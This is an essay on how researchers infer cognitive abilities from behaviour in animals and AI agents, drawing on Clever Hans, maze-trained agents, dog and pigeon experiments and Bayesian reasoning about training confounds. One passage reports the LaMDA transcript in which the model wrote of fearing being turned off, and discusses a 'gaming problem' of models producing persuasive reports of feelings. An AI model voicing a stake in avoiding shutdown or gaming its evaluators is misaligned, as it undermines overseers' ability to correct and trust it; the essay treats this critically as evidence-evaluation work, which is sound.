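# Inferring cognitive abilities from the behaviour of artificial agents and animals: why training and testing must be separated

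## What it takes to infer an ability from behaviour

Neither comparative psychology, the study of animal minds, nor artificial intelligence (AI) research can observe a cognitive ability directly, such as memory for places or the capacity to plan. Researchers in both fields set a task, record what the subject does and infer what produced the behaviour. An animal or a program may succeed because it has the ability the researchers meant to measure, or because training happened to reward some other behaviour with the same result.

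The best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that in 1904 answered questions about arithmetic, spelling, music and the calendar by tapping a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught the horse to think. The psychologist Carl Stumpf and other investigators looked for the usual tricks of animal trainers and found none. Stumpf's collaborator Oskar Pfungst later ran the experiments that explained the horse's answers, and reported them in *Clever Hans* (English edition 1911).

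Pfungst compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present knew it. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans had heard both. Hans got 3 of 31 such sums right. When the humans shared their numbers and repeated the tests, he got 29 of 31 right. With numerals on cards, he was correct in 8% of 49 trials when the questioner didn't know the answer and 98% of 42 trials when the questioner did. Pfungst alternated the two conditions, so tiredness or sulking could not explain the failures.

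He then fitted Hans with large blinders to find out which sense was involved. Hans answered correctly in two of the 35 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 in which he could. Smaller blinders had given unclear results, because Hans strained to look round them and often nobody could tell whether he had succeeded. Von Osten had counted these doubtful trials as trials without sight, so this imperfect control wrongly suggested that Hans needed no visual signal.

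The signal was a movement of the head. On asking a question, the questioner bent slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked upwards by a tiny amount, involuntarily, and Hans stopped. Pfungst could produce answers at will by making the movement deliberately, and spoil them by holding it back. (Some retellings have the horse reading faces, among them that of the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Pfungst's own account is of the head and trunk.)

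Hans received bread, carrot or sugar for right answers. He could earn these rewards about equally well by tapping out the sum or by tapping until the questioner's head moved, so they gave him no reason to learn the harder rule. His 29 right answers out of 31 do not show which rule he used, since a horse that calculates and a horse that watches heads would both be right nearly every time. A success is evidence for a skill only to the extent that it is more probable with the skill than without it, as measured by the ratio P(success | skill) / P(success | no skill). In von Osten's demonstrations that ratio was close to 1. When nobody knew the answer, a calculating horse should still have been right nearly every time, and a head-watching horse only by luck. Hans was right 3 times out of 31 in that condition, which looks like luck.

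Four terms describe what went wrong. A *skill* is a capacity that produces success across the tasks that require it, including tasks the subject never trained on. A *trained response* is behaviour that succeeds because training rewarded it in the same or very similar situations, without the skill the tester wants to measure. A *confound* is a feature of the experiment, other than the skill, that could explain the result. Hans, for example, could see a questioner who knew the answer. A *shortcut* is a rule that gives right answers on the test items by using a feature unrelated to the skill, such as stopping when the questioner's head jerks.

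### Three conditions on an experiment

Comparative psychologists now design experiments with such cases in mind. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) lists three principles that usually govern the design. The paper introduced a simulated arena, modelled on the apparatus psychologists use with animals, in which AI agents look for food among walls, ramps and boxes.

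One example is the radial maze, which researchers use to study spatial memory in rats. It has corridors running out from a centre, with food in them.

1. The task may rely on basic functions that the experimenter can take for granted or has already demonstrated. The rat can walk, it can see, and it wants food.
2. Beyond those functions, success must require the skill under study. A rat that keeps going back down arms it has already explored is not showing spatial memory.
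3. The experimenter must remove or control everything else that could produce success, such as smells that lead the rat to the food. Differences in motivation and temperament between animals also count as confounds.

A task requires a skill only if nothing else will solve it, so requiring the skill is nearly the same job as removing the alternatives. Experimenters find the alternatives by thinking of rival explanations and testing them, which can take years. Mitchell recounts a 2007 study in which infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push the climber down, and then mostly reached for the helper. The experimenters had run controls, and they took this as a preference for kind behaviour. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the hindering scenes, the infants tended to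 choose the hinderer. The infants had not been trained, so the confound came entirely from the puppet show. The original study's first author disputed the new stimuli in 2015, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

### What training rewards and what the usual test measures

With artificial agents, the search for rival explanations has to begin with training. A *reinforcement learning agent* is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In the arena that Beyret and colleagues built, the agent receives a camera image and its own speed at every step. It then chooses one of nine actions, which combine moving forward, backward or neither with turning right, left or neither. Food adds to its reward, and each step of an episode of T steps subtracts 1/T, so an agent that finds no food loses one point in total. The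 agent chooses using a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that turns the image into a probability for each action. Its choices are close to random at first. Over a very large number of steps, a training algorithm adjusts the numbers so that actions that led to more reward become more probable.

A *large language model* is a network that takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training on a very large body of writing adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Developers usually train the model further on human judgements of its answers, and on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result.

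Both procedures score outputs. An agent may reach the food by working out a route or by following the left-hand wall, and it gets the same reward if both are equally fast. A model may complete a sum by calculating the answer or by reproducing a training passage that contained it.

A subject's *training environment* is the set of tasks, data and rewards it has learned from before the test. Its *test environment* is the set of tasks on which researchers judge it, and from which it has had no chance to learn beforehand. Machine-learning researchers customarily draw both from the same source. To train an agent on mazes, for example, they write a program that generates random mazes, let the agent practise on many of them, and test it on new ones from the same generator. This is useful because it reveals whether the agent has merely memorised particular mazes. The test score also has a clear statistical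 meaning. If the n test mazes are independent draws from the generator, the average score estimates the agent's expected score on that generator's mazes, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This is nearly all an engineer needs to know if the agent will only be used on such mazes.

The estimate does not extend to other kinds of maze, though, and a shortcut that works for everything in the source will also work on fresh samples from it. Clever Hans would have passed this sort of test indefinitely, because each new sum was a fresh sample and the head of a questioner who knew the answer jerked every time.

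Animal researchers usually want to know how an animal behaves when it first meets a type of maze. Beyret and colleagues point out that practice on similar mazes is a confound in such studies because it weakens any conclusion about navigation. The equivalent for an artificial agent is an *out-of-distribution test*, whose items differ in kind from the training items rather than being new samples from the same source. To measure navigation this way, researchers would exclude the test's maze types from the training environment, as Beyret and colleagues did for one of the two agents in a small demonstration.

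A test of an ability has to break the link between the right answer and the feature that a shortcut uses. Novelty alone does not guarantee this. Pfungst found that Hans answered just as well when the questioner did not ask the question, even silently, so switching from sums to a topic the horse had never met would not have exposed the shortcut. To choose a suitable test deliberately, a researcher needs some idea of which shortcuts the training environment made available.

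### When a test hides an ability

Researchers can also miss an ability that a system has, and stricter controls do not protect against this mistake. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) uses Noam Chomsky's distinction from linguistics between competence and performance. *Competence* is what a system knows, meaning the internal rules and states that explain a capacity. *Performance* is what the system does when a situation calls for that knowledge. People lose track of a long, nested sentence because their working memory runs out, although they know the grammar. Infants drop their toys as if gravity did not exist, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. This suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall but are too clumsy to show it when they handle toys. *Anthropocentric bias in language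 model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models.

A more disputed example is whether dogs have object permanence, the ability to keep track of things that have gone out of sight. In one standard test, the experimenter puts a reward into a movable container, takes the container to a hiding place, leaves the reward there unseen and then shows the dog the empty container. Dogs often search in the wrong place, and early researchers concluded that they lacked the ability. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, argue that the task was at fault, because dogs get distracted by the container and follow it instead. They rely on Müller, Riemer and colleagues (2014), in *The use of a displacement device negatively affects the performance of dogs*, who found that the container made dogs search worse even when the move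 was visible. If the container impairs dogs even on this easier version, their failure on the harder one is weak evidence that they can't keep track of hidden objects.

Dogs did better on simpler tasks. Miller, Rayburn-Reeves and Zentall (2009), in *What Do Dogs know about Hidden Objects?*, describe a beam with an identical container at each end. Dogs searched accurately after the beam made a quarter turn, which does not leave an empty container where the full one had been. Zentall and Pattison (2016), in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, conclude from such work that dogs can understand an unseen move.

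In *Dogs' expectations about occlusion events*, Völter, Tomašić and colleagues (2023) measured dogs' looking time and pupil size instead of having them search. They showed 14 pet dogs animations of a ball rolling behind a narrow pole. When the ball failed to come out on the other side, the dogs looked longer and their pupils widened. Because the dogs watched a video, no live experimenter could give the answer away, as Hans's questioners had. Völter and colleagues say that how well dogs master the container task is still controversial. Dogs therefore appear to expect hidden objects to go on existing, but it is less certain that they can infer an unseen transfer.

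Language models can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the skill being tested. Voudouris and colleagues give the example of sums with large numbers, such as 100,100,100 + 999,999. Models receive numbers as tokens, not individual digits, and common numbers such as 100 or 99 are single tokens, which makes such sums awkward. Researchers found that grouping digits from right to left could greatly improve accuracy. A tester looking only at the original errors might have concluded that the models could not add.

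The same evidence can look like either mistake. Image-recognition networks sometimes match human accuracy but fail on pictures with alterations too slight for a person to see. Voudouris and colleagues treat this failure as a modern case of Clever Hans, a sign that the networks rely on textures and surface patterns. Firestone is more cautious about the comparison with people, because the human eye never passes such tiny changes on to the mind. He cites an experiment in which researchers designed alterations to fool networks that viewed pictures through a model of the retina. Pictures of cats altered this way also looked like dogs to people, at least in a brief glimpse. Part of the gap between human and machine therefore lay in the eye. This does not show that the networks recognise objects as people do, and Firestone does not claim so.

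Fair conditions can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. Because signing doesn't require speech, his failure is better evidence about chimpanzees' capacity for language than other chimpanzees' failure to speak.

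An unfamiliar apparatus can hide an ability, so it helps to let the subject practise with it first. But rewarded practice is training, and it can produce a response that is later mistaken for the ability. A psychologist can limit the practice and record every trial. Whether anyone can do the same for an artificial agent depends on how its makers trained it and on what they disclose.

### The claim of 2019

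Beyret and colleagues wrote that conclusions about animal abilities require caution even after the best-designed experiments, and added, "Moving to AI makes this even harder." They reason that once researchers separate the training environment from the test environment, the choice of training tasks becomes another possible cause of any score. Their claim concerns how strongly a score supports an inference about ability, and leaves open whether a given machine has a given skill.

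This raises several questions. One is whether abilities are really harder to infer in an artificial agent than in an animal, whose species has a long evolutionary history that no experimenter controlled. Another is how well a trained agent still performs when the test differs in kind from the training. A third is whether any test can still be new to a language model that has learned from a large share of the world's published text. Where a skill and a trained response would produce the same behaviour, researchers may need evidence other than right answers, such as the rule a system states or the mechanism inside it.

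## Arguments that the inference is weaker for artificial agents

Beyret and colleagues urged extra caution with machines because the choice of training tasks can itself explain a score. Psychologists and philosophers have given other reasons, some of them in debates about consciousness or the meaning of "intelligence". Some of these reasons concern how often a machine with the skill would succeed, others concern how often a machine without it would succeed, and one concerns how plausible it was, before any test, that the machine had the skill.

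### Odds before and after a test

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. With two rival explanations of a success it takes this form:

P(skill | success) / P(trained response | success) = [P(skill) / P(trained response)] × [P(success | skill) / P(success | trained response)]

The left side is the odds, after the test, that the subject has the skill and not merely a trained response. The first bracket is those odds before the test, and the second is the likelihood ratio. "Success" means passing the whole test. The formula ignores mixed cases, such as an agent with some of the skill and some useful habits.

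Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an agent can navigate. The rival explanation for its success is that it steers for the middle of each wall, where the gaps were in every practice maze. She considers the two explanations equally likely, and the agent passes her test if it finds the food in at least 80 of 100 mazes.

| Test (all numbers invented) | Chance of a pass with the skill | Chance of a pass with the trained response | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability of the skill after a pass | Probability of the skill after a failure |
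|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New mazes from the training generator | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% | 33% |
| Maze types kept out of training | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 90% | 10% |
| The same held-out types, built with glass walls the agent has never met | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 75% | 44% |

When an agent passes a test on mazes from the training generator, the researcher learns little about whether it has the ability being tested. Doubling the number of such mazes would hardly help, since steering for the middle works in all of them. Keeping the test's maze types out of training lowers the probability that an agent without the ability will pass from 0.90 to 0.10, which makes a pass good evidence of the ability.

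The glass walls reduce the numerator, because an agent that can navigate may still bump into glass and so passes less often. A pass now raises the odds that the agent can navigate by a factor of 3 instead of 9. A failure is now very weak evidence, since it lowers her probability that the agent can navigate only from 50% to 44%. She could fix this by first letting the agent practise with a single glass wall in an open arena, as long as this doesn't teach it the mazes.

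The denominator is an average over the many possible trained responses, weighted by how plausible each one is. Suppose that, if the agent lacks the skill, there is a 5% chance that it uses a shortcut that nobody has thought of and that would pass the test. The denominator then can't fall below 0.05, and the ratio can't exceed 1/0.05 = 20, however well the agent performs. Stumpf's investigators, for example, looked for every trainer's trick they knew and still missed the movement of the head that Pfungst later found.

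### What a rat already has

A rat placed in a maze can already walk and see, wants food, and has lived among solid objects. Beyret and colleagues point out that experimenters can't assume the same of an AI system, which may not understand how objects behave or be able to avoid an obstacle or push a box. They therefore provided a "playground" where agents could learn these things first. Their tests also begin with simple food retrieval to make sure that agents have the same motivation as animals.

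Missing basic abilities make an agent's failures ambiguous, as the glass walls did, and less obviously its successes too. When a rat walks round a barrier to reach food, the experimenter can draw on earlier work about what rats see and how they move. An agent that rounds the same barrier may have no representation of a barrier. It may simply turn whenever its camera image stops changing, which would get it round most obstacles. Beyret and colleagues add that capabilities which occur together in animals can occur separately in AI, so an agent's success at a hard task does not guarantee that it can do the easy ones.

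I don't think this separates machines from animals very sharply, though, and the dogs that followed the empty container are one reason.

Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf give another example in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. In the mirror test, an experimenter marks an animal and watches whether it uses a mirror to find and remove the mark. An animal that recognises itself may still fail because the mark doesn't bother it. Motivation is easier to determine in a machine, because its designer specified the reward, whereas nobody can directly observe how hungry a rat is. However, a network may come to seek something other than what its designer meant to reward. Where it is unclear whether an agent meets basic requirements like these, experimenters can test for them separately.

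### Shared ancestry

The odds a researcher assigns before the test depend partly on what kind of thing the subject is. Suppose humans and chimpanzees both show a behaviour that their more distant relatives lack, and humans produce it by a certain mechanism. If chimpanzees use the same mechanism, it need only have evolved once, in a common ancestor, whereas if they use a different one, at least two changes must have occurred. Biologists call the preference for explanations with fewer changes cladistic parsimony. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that the shared behaviour is some evidence of a shared mechanism but need not make one probable.

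In 1894 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that nobody should explain an act by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do. For a chimpanzee, this rule, known as Morgan's canon, competes with cladistic parsimony, because common ancestry with humans is a reason to explain similar behaviour by similar mental processes. A neural network shares no ancestor with the human brain, so cladistic parsimony doesn't support attributing the higher faculty to it. Before any test results are considered, the network is therefore less likely than the chimpanzee to have that faculty.

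The argument from ancestry applies to fewer cases than it seems to, even among animals. Horses and people are both mammals, but Hans did not get his right answers by adding as people do. Cladistic parsimony applies to behaviour that two species inherited, but Hans learned his in training.

Shared ancestry is also weaker evidence when the relatives are more distant. In an essay on sentience, the capacity to feel, the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch note that the last common ancestor of humans, bees and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived more than 500 million years ago (announced by LSE, 2023; reproduced by YFile, 2023). Similar traits can also evolve separately, as vision is thought to have done at least 40 times. Researchers nevertheless draw conclusions about octopuses from experiments. Andrews and Birch even consider the distance useful, because a feature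 that recurs in distantly related lineages is more likely to be essential to sentience than an accident of one lineage.

Since ancestry affects only the prior odds, a good experiment can outweigh it. If a researcher starts with odds of 1 to 9 that an agent has a skill, and the agent passes a test it would be nine times as likely to pass with the skill as without it, the odds become even.

### Preparing a machine for the test

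Most animals are unprepared for an experimenter's apparatus, but developers can prepare a machine for a particular test and give it far more practice than an animal gets. In the small maze demonstration by Beyret and colleagues, one agent moved to the next level of difficulty only after succeeding in 85% of 600 episodes. By contrast, Pfungst's comparison using whispered sums with the horse Clever Hans had 31 trials.

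Choosing the best of many trained agents by their test scores can produce a high score without the ability being tested, just as practice on the test can. Suppose each version of an agent has a 2% chance of passing a test because its habits happen to suit the items. If a team trains 100 independent versions and reports the best, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, even though no version trained on the test. A reader who sees only the best score can't tell whether it reflects skill or selection, which is a reason for developers to report the versions they discarded. Beyret and colleagues kept their competition's tests secret until the end, and asked later users of the tests to disclose how they had trained their agents.

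Natural selection has also prepared animals, over a very long time, for tasks, such as finding food, that resemble many experiments. Beyret and colleagues therefore say that interpreting an animal's result requires knowing both its evolutionary and its individual history. But rats were never selected for their performance in the experimenter's radial maze, so they are less likely to have evolved a habit that fits that maze and little else.

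An agent trained heavily for a test may still have the skill being tested. If the training tasks vary enough, acquiring the skill may be the easiest way to score well on all of them. Heavy training therefore makes success more likely whether the agent has learned the skill or only a narrower habit. It weakens the evidence for the skill when the test resembles the training so closely that an agent with only the habit would also pass.

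### Learning from human records

In 2022 the engineer Blake Lemoine leaked conversations in which LaMDA, a Google language model, wrote of a deep fear of being turned off. Lemoine believed that LaMDA could feel. Google called his claims unfounded and fired him for violating its data security policies.

Andrews and Birch explain why the transcript is poor evidence. When a person reports fear, the report is a sign of fear. LaMDA had learned from a vast body of human writing, which contains a lot of information about which descriptions of feelings people find believable, and its designers built it to produce what a person might write in reply. We would therefore expect it to produce convincing reports of fear whether or not it felt any. Andrews and Birch call this the *gaming problem*, and it can arise without any intention to deceive.

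The problem also arises with nonverbal behaviour. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient for training doctors. When the robot registers pressure, its face shows a programmed expression of pain modelled on a typical human one. This expression is no sign that the robot is in pain, although a grimace is a good sign of pain in a human patient.

Octopuses and crabs don't learn from human records. Scientists look for pain in them through markers such as tending a wound, giving up something valuable to avoid a sufficiently harmful stimulus, and avoiding a place where the harm happened. When an animal shows a long and varied list of markers, Andrews and Birch consider sentience the best explanation. Birch also contrasts animals with AI in IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI*, saying that nobody has to worry that a mouse knows what humans find persuasive.

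A longer list of markers can be much stronger evidence, because the likelihood ratios multiply if the markers are independent under each hypothesis. Suppose that each of five such markers is three times as probable in a creature that feels pain as in one that doesn't (the numbers are invented). Observing all five then multiplies the odds that the creature feels pain by 3^5 = 243. But human records describe all five markers. If a system that doesn't feel pain has a one-in-two chance of reproducing them all from those records, observing them can at most double the odds.

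Andrews and Birch described the gaming problem for sentience, and it applies only partly to cognitive abilities. A system can write "I am afraid" without feeling fear, but to write the correct product of two long numbers it must do some calculation, unless its training text contained the answer. Gaming is a greater threat when testers rely on signs that usually accompany an ability, such as a fluent explanation or a confident tone.

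Andrews and Birch conclude that tests for AI sentience should look for deep features of a system's architecture that it can't game. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"*, a reply to a later piece by Birch, agrees that tests should include such features but suggests that the gaming problem might be solved in a way that keeps behavioural evidence useful. For instance, one could try leaving descriptions of feelings out of the training data, which would lower the denominator much as leaving out the test mazes did. But people have written so much about feelings that it would be hard to be sure nothing relevant remained.

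Andrews and Birch also write, "With animals, there is no reason to worry about gaming." That is plausible for an octopus but less plausible for the horse Clever Hans, who received bread and carrots for behaviour that persuaded people he could add.

### A machine that only looks up answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block used an extreme case of imitation to argue against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. A typist can produce only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour, so Block imagined a team of programmers listing every string that reads as a conversation in which at least one party talks sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

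The machine stores this list. When a questioner types sentence A, it finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the questioner then types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It would reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but according to Block it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and any wit in its replies comes from the programmers.

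He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other. The man's games look brilliant but are no evidence that he is good at chess.

The likelihood ratio for such a machine is exactly 1, because an intelligent speaker and the stored list would both pass every conversational test of up to an hour. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes this, and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

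The obvious objection to Block's machine is that it would be too large to build. Block supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation takes about 100 of them, which gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 strings, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is refuting a definition.

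That reply serves his purpose, but a tester needs to know about machines that could exist. A network with a trillion weights cannot store 10^1500 conversations, so a long, unrehearsed conversation is strong evidence that a machine is not just looking up answers. It is weaker evidence against a machine that combines a small store of answers with simple tricks, as Block suggests. He gives the example of Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program of about 200 lines that picked out key words and turned them into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

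Block says that if engineers gave a machine general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own, so his verdict doesn't apply to every machine that people design. Millière and Rathkopf similarly count a general algorithm for adding as competence at addition, but not a giant table of memorised sums, because the table gives no help with a new sum. A language model's training might leave it with stored answers, general procedures or some of each.

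### What is easier with machines

Artificial agents also permit experiments that nobody could run on an animal. A rat can meet its first radial maze only once, and that practice may explain its success in a second maze. A researcher can restore an agent to its state before the first test, or give each of a thousand copies a different first test. Tests of AI systems are also faster and cheaper than tests of animals, as Beyret and colleagues note, so researchers can use a wide variety of tasks for each skill.

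Retraining may be the greatest advantage, because researchers can use it to measure the denominator instead of guessing it. In the invented maze example, the researcher could train a second agent only on mazes with central gaps, check that it steers for the middle, and count how often it passes the test. She could also train a third agent on mazes without that regularity. Pfungst would have had to raise more horses to do the same for Hans.

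A thousand copies of one network are still one subject, so their agreement shows little about what the same training would produce a second time. Beyret and colleagues ran each of their two training regimes from four random starting points, which is closer to testing four animals in each regime. Researchers with access to a network can also examine its internals for the mechanism behind its answers, but outsiders who test a commercial language model often can't see its weights, retrain it or check what it learned from.

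The 2019 claim doesn't hold equally for every artificial agent. A small agent with published code and a recorded training history may be easier to interpret than a rat, while a large language model whose developer discloses little is probably harder.

### Double standards

Some philosophers suspect that sceptics hold machines to a higher standard than people. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, uses Cameron Buckner's term *anthropofabulation* for judging machines against an inflated picture of human competence. People also rely on superficial cues and repeat things they have memorised, so if these habits are disqualifying in a test, people should be given the test as well.

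Millière and Rathkopf find that researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence differently to humans and language models. Psychologists accept that a human subject may succeed at a task without the competence being tested, or fail despite having it. With language models, researchers almost always consider only the first possibility. Millière and Rathkopf call the neglect of the second *auxiliary oversight*, because it overlooks auxiliary factors, which are causes of failure other than a lack of the competence.

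Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank examined whether models are sensitive to grammar. A tester can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better, or directly compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences. Hu and Frank found that the direct comparison gave different and often better results. Answering a question about grammar is an extra demand, and a model may fail to meet it even when its probabilities favour the right sentence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, makes a similar point about tests of whether a model can track a character's false belief. A model that can't answer in the required format may still give the right continuation a higher probability.

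Unequal test conditions can have the same effect. Yair Lakretz and colleagues had found that people did better than language models on verbs separated from their subjects by nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. Examples in a prompt are a form of practice, so they may have taught the models something, just as the training may have taught the people.

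A model may also lack enough computation. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built one that can repeat an internal processing step as many times as the tester allows. Millière and Rathkopf show it completing a sentence about someone who was making lamps from glow sticks in mason jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. With the same weights and the same question, the model favoured "jars" after a few steps and "glow sticks" after more.

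They also object to *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a machine's solution to a problem can't be general if it differs from the one people use. A model might add by a method no person uses and still add any two numbers correctly.

Testers can accept these points without giving every subject the same controls. If a model was probably trained on the test items, its success is weaker evidence than the success of a person who hasn't seen them, and it is fair to ask for more evidence from the model. A tester applies a double standard by explaining away the model's successes by its training, ignoring the person's schooling, and excusing only the person's mistakes.

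A defender of any system can always blame its failure on some auxiliary factor, so such explanations need their own controls and deserve little weight if they make no testable prediction. Lampinen attributed the failures to missing context, which predicts that supplying the context should remove them, and it did.

### Which explanation is the default

Morgan's canon puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the higher ability. In *Not null enough* (2018), William Bausman and Marta Halina object to a common defence of this rule, in which researchers label the simpler explanation the "null hypothesis" and accept it until somebody refutes it, as if statistics required this. Bausman and Halina call such explanations *pseudo-null hypotheses*.

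A statistical null hypothesis makes a definite prediction. For example, an animal choosing at random between two doors has about a 2% chance of being right 15 or more times out of 20. A score that high is grounds for rejecting random choice, but not for preferring a skill to a trained response, since both predict high scores. The hypothesis that the behaviour is only a trained response predicts no particular score until someone specifies the response and the training. Bausman and Halina argue that treating such an explanation as the null hypothesis disguises a preference for simplicity as a rule of statistics.

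It is also unclear which explanation is simpler. Looking up sums in a table is a less impressive way to add than column addition, but the table takes much longer to write down. A table of every sum of two numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries, whereas column addition needs only 100 single-digit sums and a rule for carrying.

There are better reasons to start out sceptical. Past cases may show that a certain kind of success usually had a mundane explanation, which is a reason to give the skill a lower probability at the outset. Wrongly crediting a system with a skill may also do harm, as when people are going to rely on it. That risk can justify demanding strong evidence before acting, but it doesn't make the system less likely to have the skill.

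If neither explanation is favoured by default, the sceptic also needs to support theirs with evidence. Pfungst named the cue that Hans used and showed that Hans failed without it. A sceptic about a machine needs to be as specific, naming a response, a training history that would have rewarded it, and a test on which that response should fail.

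## Animal experiments that controlled what the subject had learned

To attribute an animal's success to training, we need to know what the training was, and for most animals nobody does. In 1917 the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler reported an apparent case of insight in a chimpanzee. He had placed a banana out of reach in the corner of a room, with a wooden crate about 2.5 metres away from it. Six chimpanzees jumped for the banana and failed. Then one of them paced for several minutes, suddenly moved the crate near the banana, sprang upwards and tore it down. Köhler thought that such sudden, smooth solutions could not come from trial and error, but nobody knew much about what his chimpanzees had already done with boxes.

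Later experimenters got round this by deciding for themselves what their subjects would learn.

### Pigeons, a box and a banana

Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984), in *'Insight' in the pigeon*, gave Köhler's problem to a species that normally neither pushes objects towards targets nor climbs on them to reach things. The training had three parts:

1. The birds learned to push a small cardboard box towards a green spot, which the experimenters placed at random positions along the base of the wall. The experimenters rewarded aimless pushes at first, then only pushes towards the spot, from greater and greater distances. They also *extinguished* pushing when the spot was absent, meaning that they withheld reward until the birds gave it up. Three of the birds took one, four and eight weeks to become proficient.
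2. In separate sessions, the birds learned to climb onto a box fixed to the floor and peck a toy banana hanging above it.
3. Each bird spent time alone with the banana out of reach until it no longer jumped or flew at it.

In the test, the banana hung 41 cm above the floor, the box stood somewhere else and there was no green spot. At first the birds stretched towards the banana and looked back and forth between it and the box. Then, rather suddenly, they began pushing the box towards the banana, correcting its course. They stopped in the right place, climbed onto the box and pecked the banana. Other birds took the same test after different training.

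| What the birds had learned | Birds | What happened in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing towards a target, climbing and pecking, not jumping or flying at the banana | 4 | All solved it. One took 24 minutes, the last four of them after the experimenters had dimmed some very bright filming lights |
| The same, but still free to jump and fly | 1 | Jumped and flew for several minutes, then solved it at about 7 minutes |
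| Climbing and pecking, and pushing in no particular direction | 2 | Pushed the box over much of the floor. One happened to stop in the right place after more than 14 minutes, then climbed and pecked |
| Climbing and pecking, but no pushing | 2 | Never pushed the box |
| Pecking, but no climbing | 2 | Stretched towards the banana and gave up |

Six of the eleven birds reached the banana, including all five with the full set of skills. The sample is small, but this pattern is unlikely to be luck. If training made no difference, the chance of all five being among the six would be 6 in 462, or 1 in 77. Epstein and colleagues concluded that climbing was probably critical to solving the problem, and directional pushing to solving it efficiently.

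The solution was new, because nobody had ever rewarded a bird for pushing the box towards the banana. The birds combined parts that had been rewarded separately. Epstein later increased the number of parts. In *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Three Repertoires* (1985), a pigeon learned to climb, to push and to peck the banana as three separate behaviours. In *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon* (1987), another pigeon also learned to open a door. When the banana was out of reach and the box was behind the door, the bird quickly combined all four behaviours.

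Epstein and colleagues tentatively explained the behaviour without appealing to insight. They suggested that the banana and the box at first prompted different behaviours, and that this conflict looked like puzzlement. Reaching for the banana soon faded because it had recently gone unrewarded, and the bird pushed the box instead. Once the box was under the banana, the bird climbed and pecked, as it had learned to do in that arrangement.

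The account doesn't fully explain why the birds pushed the box towards the banana and not somewhere else, as its authors acknowledged. Some birds that had learned to push the box to the spot, but had never learned to peck the banana, didn't push the box towards the banana in the test. They began to do so once they had learned to peck it. Apparently they pushed towards the banana because it had become important to them in another way.

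### Did the pigeons know what the box was for?

Cook and Fowler (2013), in *"Insight" in pigeons*, repeated the experiment with two birds. The first pushed the box around the arena for 20 minutes, often passing near the banana, but never climbed up to peck it. Rereading the 1984 paper, Cook and Fowler noticed that they had left out the step of extinguishing pushing in the absence of the target, in their case a black dot. Their bird may have learned simply to push until food arrived. After they added that step and a two-second delay before the reward, the bird solved the problem in 128 seconds, and every push moved the box closer to the banana. The second bird had the revised training from the start and solved the problem in 166 seconds.

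This first failure shows how much a small detail of training can matter. If Cook and Fowler had stopped there, they might have concluded that pigeons can't combine what they have learned.

They then tested whether the birds understood that the box was something to stand on. Pigeons learned to push two blue boxes to the dot equally well. One had a flat top, and the other had a funnel and blunt metal spikes on top, so a bird could not stand on it. A bird that understood what the box was for should ignore the spiked one.

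One pigeon that had solved the original problem pushed both boxes around and never reached the banana in two tests of about ten minutes. In the first, it moved the spiked box 138 cm and the flat one 108 cm. Another pigeon reached the banana in all three of its tests with two boxes, after 214, 262 and 57 seconds. In its first test it mostly moved the flat box, which looked like understanding, but in the second it spent most of the first two minutes pushing the spiked one. With only the flat box present, it needed 24 seconds. It could tell the boxes apart, since it quickly learned to push only the spiked box when only pushing that box earned food.

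These results fit the linked-behaviours explanation, which predicts that two boxes with the same history of reward will compete. They are weaker evidence that pigeons can't understand what a box is for. The birds had learned to stand on other boxes but never on the flat blue one, and Cook and Fowler accept that practice on it might have helped. A second box that had also earned food may simply have distracted them. Still, solving the one-box problem smoothly is no longer good evidence of understanding, because one of the birds that did so treated a useless box much like a useful one.

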